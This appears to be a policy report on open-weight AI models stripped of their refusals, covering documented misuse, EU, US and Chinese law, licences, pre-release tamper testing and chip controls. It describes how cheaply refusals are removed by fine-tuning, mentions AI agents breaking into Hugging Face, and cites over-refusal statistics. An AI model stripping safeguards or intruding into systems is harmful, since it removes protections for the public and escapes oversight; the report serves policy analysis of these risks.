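The number is a poor measure of harm. People often publish the same altered model in several compressed sizes, so 6,500 entries could represent far fewer distinct models. Uploaders choose the tags themselves, and nobody has checked whether all of these models really stopped refusing. The count also leaves out untagged models, models on other sites, and copies that people keep private. Many open-weight models are too small to help with anything difficult, so one stripped copy of a leading model could matter more than thousands of small ones.

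People also have legitimate reasons to want stripped models. Security teams test their own networks with the kinds of attack criminals use, and closed models can refuse to help, as Hugging Face's staff found in July. Someone building a filter for abusive messages needs examples of abuse. Safety researchers need models that don't refuse requests so they can measure what an attacker could do, and the gpt-oss study depended on making one.

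Others are tired of models that refuse harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) includes 250 safe questions that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. That model is old, and a developer can fix the problem with better training rather than by removing every refusal. Still, a user who can't retrain a model may find a stripped copy the quickest solution.

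These benefits are narrower than those of open weights in general. One of Mozilla's examples of what open weights make possible, an app that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves for farmers without a phone signal, can use a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks.

### Documented misuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, has the strongest evidence that people misuse altered models. In 2023 its analysts found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. They examined 11,108 and judged 2,978 to be criminal under UK law. Offenders were using openly available image models, which they could run and fine-tune offline, and had fine-tuned some to depict particular children.

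The IWF also identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Some may not have come from open models, and better detection may explain part of the increase. But the harm is real, and because the images and videos are themselves the crime, an investigator doesn't have to prove that a model gave someone an idea they later acted on. The marginal risk is also easier to see than in hacking or biology, because producing such material used to require a real child or considerable skill with image editing.

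Documented cases in cybercrime are more mixed. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that used an open-weight model on Hugging Face to write commands, then ran them on the victim's computer. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments associate with Russian military intelligence. The attackers used an ordinary hosted model and did not need to remove its safeguards. The hacker OALABS investigated, who had at least 14 victims, used closed models.

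*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them.

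On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*. Neither this warning nor the NCSC's establishes how many of the attacks used open-weight models, or how many of those models were stripped. The NCSC's warning does support the view that low prices attract attackers, as AISI's cost comparisons would suggest. It also identifies resold access as an alternative, so attackers could still use AI if open-weight models disappeared.

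A prominent recent case in biology involved a closed model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* refers to a September 2026 disclosure that people had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. The case shows some interest among users, but it is not direct evidence about stripped models.

### Why misuse of private copies is rarely seen

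Developers can monitor how people use closed models but not privately run copies of open-weight models, so closed models will make up a larger share of published misuse cases than of actual misuse.

The bias could be large. Suppose there are 1,000 cases of misuse of closed models and 1,000 of private copies. If investigators discover 10% of the first and 0.5% of the second, the public hears of 100 cases involving closed models and five involving private copies. Someone who looked only at the published cases would conclude that closed models were 20 times as dangerous. But if investigators had discovered most misuse of private copies, the same five cases would mean that such misuse was rare.

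Investigators usually have to infer from the damage whether a stripped model was used. An abuse image is visible evidence, and sometimes it contains traces of the software that made it. A phishing email or a piece of malware may look the same whether a person, a closed model or a stripped one wrote it. Investigators could identify the use of a model in the Ukrainian case because the malware contained its requests to the model. If the attackers had generated the commands beforehand on their own machine, the malware would not have contained those requests.

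Failed attempts are even harder to count. Someone who spends a month asking a stripped model about pathogens and then gives up leaves no victim, and probably no trace outside a single computer. Police may learn of the attempt if they seize that computer for another reason. A lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that attempts are rare, but better evidence that no large attack has succeeded, because people would notice a major attack even if investigators never learned which model had helped.

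## Which laws already cover open-weight models and those who modify them?

The European Union's AI Act puts safety duties on companies that publish the weights of a powerful model, and California has a lighter law of the same kind. Neither puts any real duty on someone who downloads the model and removes its refusals, because both laws apply based on how much computing is used in training, and removing refusals takes very little computing. Criminal law applies to a person who uses such a modified model to break into a network, but usually only after the damage is done.

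### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act regulates "providers" of general-purpose AI models. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market, even for free. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that uploading weights to a site such as Hugging Face counts as putting the model on the market, and that the developer remains the provider even though another company runs the site. Under European Commission guidance, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

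Under the EU AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Article 53* lifts the first two duties for open-source models. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute it. None of the four duties addresses misuse, so the exemption reduces paperwork with little loss of safety.

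The rules are much stricter for a model with systemic risk, the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model. An open licence does not exempt such a model. Under Recital 104 of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), openness is not "a sufficient reason" for an exemption. The developer must run adversarial tests on the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

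The duty to reduce risks is harder to meet for an open-weight model, because only the safeguards built into its weights still apply after release. The Act does not forbid publishing the weights, but the developer must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the Commission can disagree.

These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market in August 2025 comply, which leaves another eight months for the original DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama 3.

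The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, though this would not affect copies people had already downloaded. The Commission has to know about a problem before it can act. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### The Code of Practice

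Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that does not sign the code must still obey the Act and demonstrate its compliance some other way.

Of these rules, the safety chapter comes closest to addressing tampering. Signatories promise safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and they must take into account how they release the model. The chapter lists initially withholding the weights as one possible safeguard.

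How much this requires depends on what "robust enough" means. No developer has built refusals that survive determined fine-tuning, so on a strict reading a signatory could not publish any model that is acceptably safe only with its refusals intact. On a loose reading, it could comply by adding a defence that outside testers have already broken. The Commission has the power to decide which reading applies, and its choice would matter more for open-weight models than most of the Act's other provisions.

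The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign. No major Chinese developer was on the list, so the companies behind the strongest open-weight models of 2026 had not made the promise about fine-tuning. Mistral had made that promise but later came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, so signing is weak evidence of careful practice.

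### When does a modifier become a provider?

Someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical test, the guidelines count the modifier as a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

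For a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations, the mark is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. A common estimate of the computing needed to train a model with $N$ weights on $D$ word fragments is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

because each fragment takes about two operations per weight to process and another four to work out how the weights should change. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on a million fragments therefore takes

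$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^6 \approx 4 \times 10^{17}$$

operations, about eight million times less than the mark. To become a provider, the person would have to train the model on roughly eight trillion fragments. A million is already generous for removing refusals, since Dombrowski and colleagues stripped Llama models with 51 examples.

Modifications that use more compute also fall below the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on about 300 million tokens to try to restore the biology knowledge that filtering had removed. Doing the same to a model with 70 billion parameters would take about $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, some 26,000 times below the threshold. Anthropic spent about 2,200 processor-hours removing GLM-5.3's safeguards. Assuming each processor performed $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, the total was about $3 \times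 10^{21}$ operations, or a thousandth of the threshold.

A modifier who doesn't know how much computing was used to train the original model can use a fixed threshold, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. For a model with systemic risk, that threshold is one third of $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which gives the same result as the example. The few modifiers who exceed the threshold have duties only for their own changes, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

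The threshold is deliberately high. The FAQ says modifiers should become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which is reasonable, since a clinic that fine-tunes a model to write medical notes should not have to document it as if it had built the model. But computing power is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is. A harmless company could become a provider by training a model on eight trillion more tokens of Portuguese text, while removing every refusal from the most capable open-weight model in the world would not make anyone a provider.

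Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the one-third rule applies only to modifiers other than the original developer, whose own fine-tuning is covered by its duties for the original model. Z.ai would therefore be responsible for a version of GLM-5.3 without refusals if it published one itself. If someone else uploaded an identical file, it is unclear whether anyone would be responsible for it, beyond any duty Z.ai had to foresee the modification.

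The Commission might be able to close this gap without a new law. The test for a significant change comes from its own guidelines, which it can revise. Slaughter and May describe the compute threshold as indicative. Removing the refusals from a model with systemic risk could plausibly count as a significant change to that risk.

A duty to document changes would probably do little on its own to deter people who upload models stripped of their safeguards, because they can do so under pseudonyms.

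A different EU rule avoids the problem because it has no compute threshold. 高 reports that since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent. The ban depends on what a system produces, so it can cover an image model fine-tuned on a home computer. It also addresses the best-documented misuse of altered models.

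### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new model available, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The framework and risk assessment duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

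SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so a developer has to publish the required report before uploading the weights. But the state sets no minimum standard and cannot block a release. A developer could publish a model whose refusals anyone can remove, as long as it described its approach honestly and followed its own framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

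California's law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) notes that the law excludes risks from publicly accessible information. The statute counts information as public only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model (a general model trained on broad data), so what one open-weight model reveals can't excuse the release of the next.

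People who modify open-weight models have almost as few legal obligations in California as in Europe. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the $10^{26}$ threshold for frontier developers counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. But the statute defines a developer by the computing that person has used or intends to use, so someone who adds $4 \times 10^{17}$ operations to another company's model falls far below the threshold. The duty to report unauthorised changes to a model's weights that cause death or injury doesn't apply either, because an open licence authorises the changes.

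Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses the same $10^{26}$ threshold and, after amendments, the same revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act's main addition is a regulator, the state's Department of Financial Services, which has broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could use these powers to ask developers how well their models' safeguards withstand fine-tuning.

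Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The laws in all three states are at some risk because President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

### Anthropic's compute figures

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that many leading models may fall below the American thresholds. It published the figures alongside *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an essay by its chief science officer. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and many took far fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that the operation count includes the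 later stages of training.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, suggests that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded the threshold. If one did, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under California law. But the state's duties apply to frontier models, so the law would not require a report before the release of a Claude model below the threshold, however capable it was. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a less careful developer with an equally efficient model could release the weights without one.

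The EU's threshold is $10^{25}$ operations, so a model can use much less than $10^{26}$ and still exceed it. More efficient training may eventually bring such models below the EU's threshold too. If the computing needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would take $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ in two years and $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ in three, which is below both thresholds.

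Distillation adds to the problem because a developer that trains a small model on a large one's answers benefits from the large model's training without necessarily having to count the compute used for that training. When the EU drafted its rules, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also rely on distillation, synthetic data and other methods whose compute the rules often leave out.

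Compute thresholds are still useful because developers can estimate training compute before training begins, and because the thresholds spare thousands of small companies from rules meant for a few large ones. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) defended them on roughly these grounds but called for regulators to update them and combine them with other measures. California's SB 53 includes a procedure for updates, requiring a state department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape the law for years.

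Lowering the thresholds would bring more developers under the law but still wouldn't cover those who modify models. Even a threshold of $10^{20}$ operations would be more than 200 times too high to cover the fine-tuning example above, and it would cover a great deal of ordinary research. Kaplan discusses another possible measure, pretraining loss, which is how well a model predicts text before its later training. This would also miss the removal of refusals, because refusals come from the later training.

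### China's rules

China regulates services more than models. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers generative AI services to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. The measures clearly cover a company that runs a public chatbot there, but appear not to cover one that only uploads weights for people abroad to download.

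Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 includes a direct test of refusals. The provider must have at least 500 questions that its service should refuse, and the service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. The provider must also have another 500 questions that the service should answer, and the service may refuse no more than 5% of those. This limit stops a developer from passing by refusing everything.

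The test is a limited safeguard for open-weight models. It applies to a complete service, so a company can pass with the help of keyword filters that are not included in the model download. It also doesn't measure how the model responds after fine-tuning. As Graham Webster has pointed out, Chinese rules are mostly about political content and social stability, so a model with a high refusal rate may still help with hacking.

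China is stricter than the EU or California towards some modifiers. Anyone who fine-tunes a model and offers it to the Chinese public is responsible for the service, no matter how little computing power the fine-tuning used. This would cover a company selling access in Shanghai to a model stripped of its safeguards, but not a person running one in private or a criminal group in another country.

### Three bills in Congress

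As of December 4, 2026, Congress was considering three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require advanced models to be evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, whereas in July the original FRONTIER Act would have replaced the "patchwork" of state rules with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

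| Bill | Who would test models | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | A government order, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Federal safety standards and a power to block |

Hashim and colleagues describe no separate rules for open weights in any of the bills, so each bill's effect on them has to be inferred from how it would handle releases. The MONITOR Act fits open weights best, because a developer would need permission before uploading them, and after the upload it is too late to stop the release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to step in before the upload, and it would have no federal standard for showing that the model was too easy to tamper with. The SAFE AI Act would require models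 to be tested even before a company used them internally, which would give the regulator more time.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also promises emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Like the EU's withdrawal orders, these powers would not reach copies already downloaded. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It is unclear whether that would include a crime committed with a copy stripped of its safeguards, since the criminal intended it.

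The choice of tests would matter as much as the choice of evaluators. If evaluators tested an open-weight model only with its refusals in place, they could approve one that becomes dangerous after a few hours of fine-tuning. An American approval requirement would not bind Z.ai or Moonshot when they publish from China, although Congress could restrict American companies that host their models. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start, and in that time open-weight models could surpass today's best closed models at hacking.

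### Can a licence forbid misuse?

Some developers attach conditions to their weights. Meta's Llama licences come with a policy that prohibits using the models for weapons, malicious software and other crimes. Other licences hardly restrict use. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the material as long as they keep the copyright notice.

To enforce a ban on misuse, a developer must first detect the misuse, which is difficult when the model runs on a private machine. It then needs a legal basis, such as contract law. But a contract generally binds only people who accepted it, and someone who gets a copy without safeguards from a stranger may never have seen the terms. Even against someone who did accept, the developer would usually have to show a loss of its own, and most of the harm from a cyberattack falls on the victim.

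Copyright would be more powerful, because it applies even to people who never agreed to the licence terms. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright. But it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since a training program rather than a person chooses the numbers. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court held that a breach infringes copyright only if it involves something copyright controls, such as copying. The court treated a game's ban on automated players as only a contractual promise, and a ban on using a model for hacking looks much the same.

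Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an early Llama model, although Meta's terms forbade military use. Meta called the use unauthorised, but it had no practical way to take the model back.

The EU AI Act also gives developers a reason to keep their licences permissive. Its open-source exemption requires a licence that allows modification, so a developer that banned all changes to its model would lose the exemption. The Commission's guidelines do allow narrow, proportionate restrictions on uses that seriously threaten safety. Models with systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption, so their developers could forbid the removal of safeguards without losing anything under the Act.

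Such a term would mostly influence people with something to lose. A hospital's lawyers will read the licence, and a cloud company may refuse a customer who openly breaks it. A hosting site that receives a complaint from the developer has a clearer reason to remove a copy whose safeguards have been stripped out. The risk of a lawsuit over licence terms is unlikely to deter a ransomware gang, which is already committing serious crimes.

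## Which measures could act before weights are released?

Governments could require developers to have a model tested before they publish its weights, and could block the release if the model is too dangerous with its refusals removed. The United States has only a voluntary review, and the version officials showed companies in August 2026 excluded open-weight models. Developers can also delay a release, and governments can restrict chips and distillation, but these steps mostly postpone the danger. All of these measures are weaker because the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which US regulators can't control directly.

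### Why a test must include tampering

Evaluators should test what people will be able to use. For a closed model, that is the whole service, including filters and account checks, while for an open-weight model it is any version that someone could cheaply make from the download. An evaluator who tested only the published version of GLM-5.3 would have credited Z.ai with refusals that Anthropic largely removed for a few thousand dollars.

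Testers would therefore start with the model as the developer plans to publish it, then strip its refusals and measure its dangerous abilities again, using the software tools an attacker would have. They could also train it to be better at the harmful task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A rule for passing might be

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}(b)} D\big(a(\theta)\big) \le T,$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\mathcal{A}(b)$ is every form of tampering that costs no more than $b$, $D$ measures how much the altered model helps with a particular harm, and $T$ is the most the regulator will accept. The model passes only if its worst altered version stays within the limit.

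The budget $b$ matters as much as the limit. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could remove GLM-5.3's refusals for $1,200. By that estimate, the refusals would hold up in a test with a $1,000 budget but not in one with a $2,000 budget. Published weights also stay the same while tampering gets cheaper and the software around models improves, so a regulator would have to set $b$ and $T$ based on what attackers could do a few years after release.

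The computing for a test would be affordable. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on their Firefox experiment, which is a lot for a nonprofit, but even a $1 million test would be 0.1% of a $1 billion research budget. The time a test takes is a bigger drawback, and most of the political argument is about that.

### Who would run the test, and what would block a release?

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a testing law for developers that train models with more than $10^{25}$ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The law would require them to test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the others worse. They would also have to engage an independent evaluator and give it access to their most capable models and unredacted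 risk reports. The evaluator would publish a review.

A company that picks its own evaluator has reason to pick a lenient one. Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, and says that ideally a government agency would be able to evaluate models itself. The US government already had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic by May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

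Anthropic sets out several ways to block dangerous models but doesn't choose among them. An agency could act if a developer skipped a required evaluation, used an unqualified evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the evaluation found that a model "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency could impose fines or forbid further releases until the developer fixed the problem. To prevent abuse, the law could require the agency to go to court first and could bar it from acting on its own estimate of the risk.

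The proposal fits closed models better than open-weight ones. It does not explicitly require evaluators to tamper with a model, so a regulator would have to interpret "as deployed" to include any changes people could make after downloading the weights. It would let an agency restrict access to a model already in use, but this works only for hosted models. For open-weight models, the evaluation and any court case would have to finish before the weights are released.

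The size limits are also a problem. A company with little revenue and a research budget of $300 million could publish a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations without ever facing the test. Attackers could misuse that model regardless of how much its developer earns. Anthropic says a threshold based on capabilities may make sense over time, but for open weights it would make sense from the start.

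In the US, a power to stop publication may also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. The Supreme Court required such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), holding that the censor must prove its case and that a court must rule promptly. Making the agency go to court first would help meet that standard, though it could add to the delay.

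### The voluntary US review

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary review of advanced models before release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, secured the voluntary terms and a 30-day limit. He also pushed for a clause stating that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

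Officials reviewed the framework's details with companies on August 4 but did not publish them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and it defines neither term clearly. If the aim is to prevent misuse, these priorities are backwards, because a developer can repair or withdraw a closed model after a bad release. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described reports nine days later that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models. The framework was still unpublished in October, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models it covered.

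One drawback of secret tests is that developers can't prepare for them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics worry the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge so that people can see and question its decisions.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

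Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, and reports soon followed that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, a group of companies responded with an open letter defending open weights. An early copy of the letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, has 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend after first abstaining. By August 3, the letter had more than 270 signatories.

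The letter, which also appears as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But it argues that prohibition is the wrong response, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' own, and closed models can fail or be breached in ways outsiders can't see. If everyone depends on a few closed providers, each becomes a single point of failure. The letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms".

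Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on July 27 that his company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition but would do nothing about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He asked instead for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with chip controls and action against large-scale distillation.

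Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years to produce and distribute. Hacking may be different, because Mozilla can send a fix to Firefox users within days, and Hugging Face's staff defended themselves with an open-weight model. The letter's comparison with open-source software is weaker. Maintainers can fix the flaws that volunteers find in a program, and users have good reason to install the fixes, but if researchers find that a model's refusals are easy to remove, the people who want to remove them will keep the old copy.

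Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft rents out computers, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. But they disagree less than the publicity suggested. The letter calls for rigorous evaluation and doesn't oppose testing before release. The remaining dispute is over what counts as a demonstrated harm. If only damage that has already happened counts, a regulator would have to wait for a disaster before acting, and by then the weights would be widely copied. The letter is compatible with what Amodei wants if a laboratory test on a tampered model is enough to demonstrate harm.

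In December, the Business Software Alliance was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Would testing slow the US while China stayed free?

Sacks thinks compulsory testing would make the US lose its lead. When K3 came out, he complained that America was "tying itself in knots" and that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). In August he called the idea a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Sacks argues models would wait in long queues for approval while China adopted no such constraints. Sacks also accuses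 Anthropic of seeking rules that only it could easily follow.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 gives some evidence of how long such a wait would be. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the model to selected partners on June 26, and the administration cleared a broad launch by July 8, about 12 days later. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites this as proof that the system is voluntary in name only, since OpenAI had just watched the government force Anthropic's models offline. In June, Sacks put the US lead over China at six to nine months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. A 30-day review would use up between a ninth and a sixth of that lead.

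But that loss would not grow with each model. If every release waits 30 days, the public lead shrinks by 30 days once and then stays the same, provided that developers can keep working during the wait. However, the August framework would limit employees' access to a model during its review, which could slow research at companies that use their newest models to build the next ones.

A backlog would do more damage. If an agency could finish 10 reviews a month and developers submitted 12, 24 models would be waiting after a year, and a new one would wait about 2.4 months for its review to start. This is a good reason to test only the most capable models and to give the agency enough staff. Amodei also says that Anthropic's proposals generally exempt smaller competitors, which partly answers the charge of self-interest but leaves the gap in coverage described above.

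Kahn replies to Sacks that restaurants and carmakers still compete under safety rules, and that China already has stricter rules than the US on labelling AI-generated content. Neither point shows that China would test models for hacking. Sacks is right about the basic difficulty with open weights, because an American test would screen Amazon's Ergo but miss stronger Chinese models such as Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica making a similar argument about American restrictions in general.

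A national test would still be useful for American models as they improve and would give other countries a method to copy, but it would not close the gap by itself.

### What Z.ai's two-week delay achieved

A developer can release a model in stages, giving a few people access first and publishing the weights later. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, publishing four versions of increasing size over nearly nine months while researchers looked for misuse. Two graduate students published their own copy of the largest version before OpenAI did, so even then one company could not delay the technology for long.

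When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks. Axios reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments while Z.ai tested it and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

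Some of those projects are more secure as a result, and attackers who download the model can't exploit the flaws that partners fixed during the fortnight. The delay cost Z.ai little, because it could sell access to the hosted model in the meantime. It also set a precedent, because a leading Chinese developer had publicly accepted a model's hacking ability as a reason to wait.

Two weeks is very little time for repairs, though. Fixing 1,000 serious flaws in that time would take about 71 fixes a day, and users would then have to install them. The delay also ended on a schedule Z.ai had announced at the start, so the release did not depend on the model passing a test. Z.ai's strengthened refusal training did not last either, since modified versions appeared online within days of the release.

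The delay did not cover the whole model family. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash (320 billion weights) while those of the full model (753 billion) were still unreleased. Even Flash built a working chain of Chrome exploits in Anthropic's tests. Defenders therefore had less than two weeks before attackers could download a capable model.

A longer delay would help more but would also hurt the developer more. Moonshot published the weights of K3 in late July and those of K3.1 Pro in early November. If it had held each back for six months, K3's weights would still be private, and K3.1 Pro would already have overtaken K3 on Moonshot's own service. Hospitals and small businesses could still get most of the benefits of open weights from a six-month-old model. The developer would lose the publicity of offering the newest model, and a rival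 that didn't wait could take its users.

### Limiting access to chips

Chip controls act much earlier, by making it harder to train a powerful model. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". Advanced chips are a better place to apply them than the published file, because anyone can copy the file, whereas few companies can make the chips and each chip has to be shipped somewhere.

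Until recently, Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to overseas chips entirely. Moonshot has an interest in the outcome, but its forecast suggests that the rule restricts computing power it needs.

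A simple model gives a sense of how much time such controls could buy. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of $f$ each year, and a control leaves a developer with $1/k$ of the computing it would otherwise have had. The developer reaches that ability later by

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln f}$$

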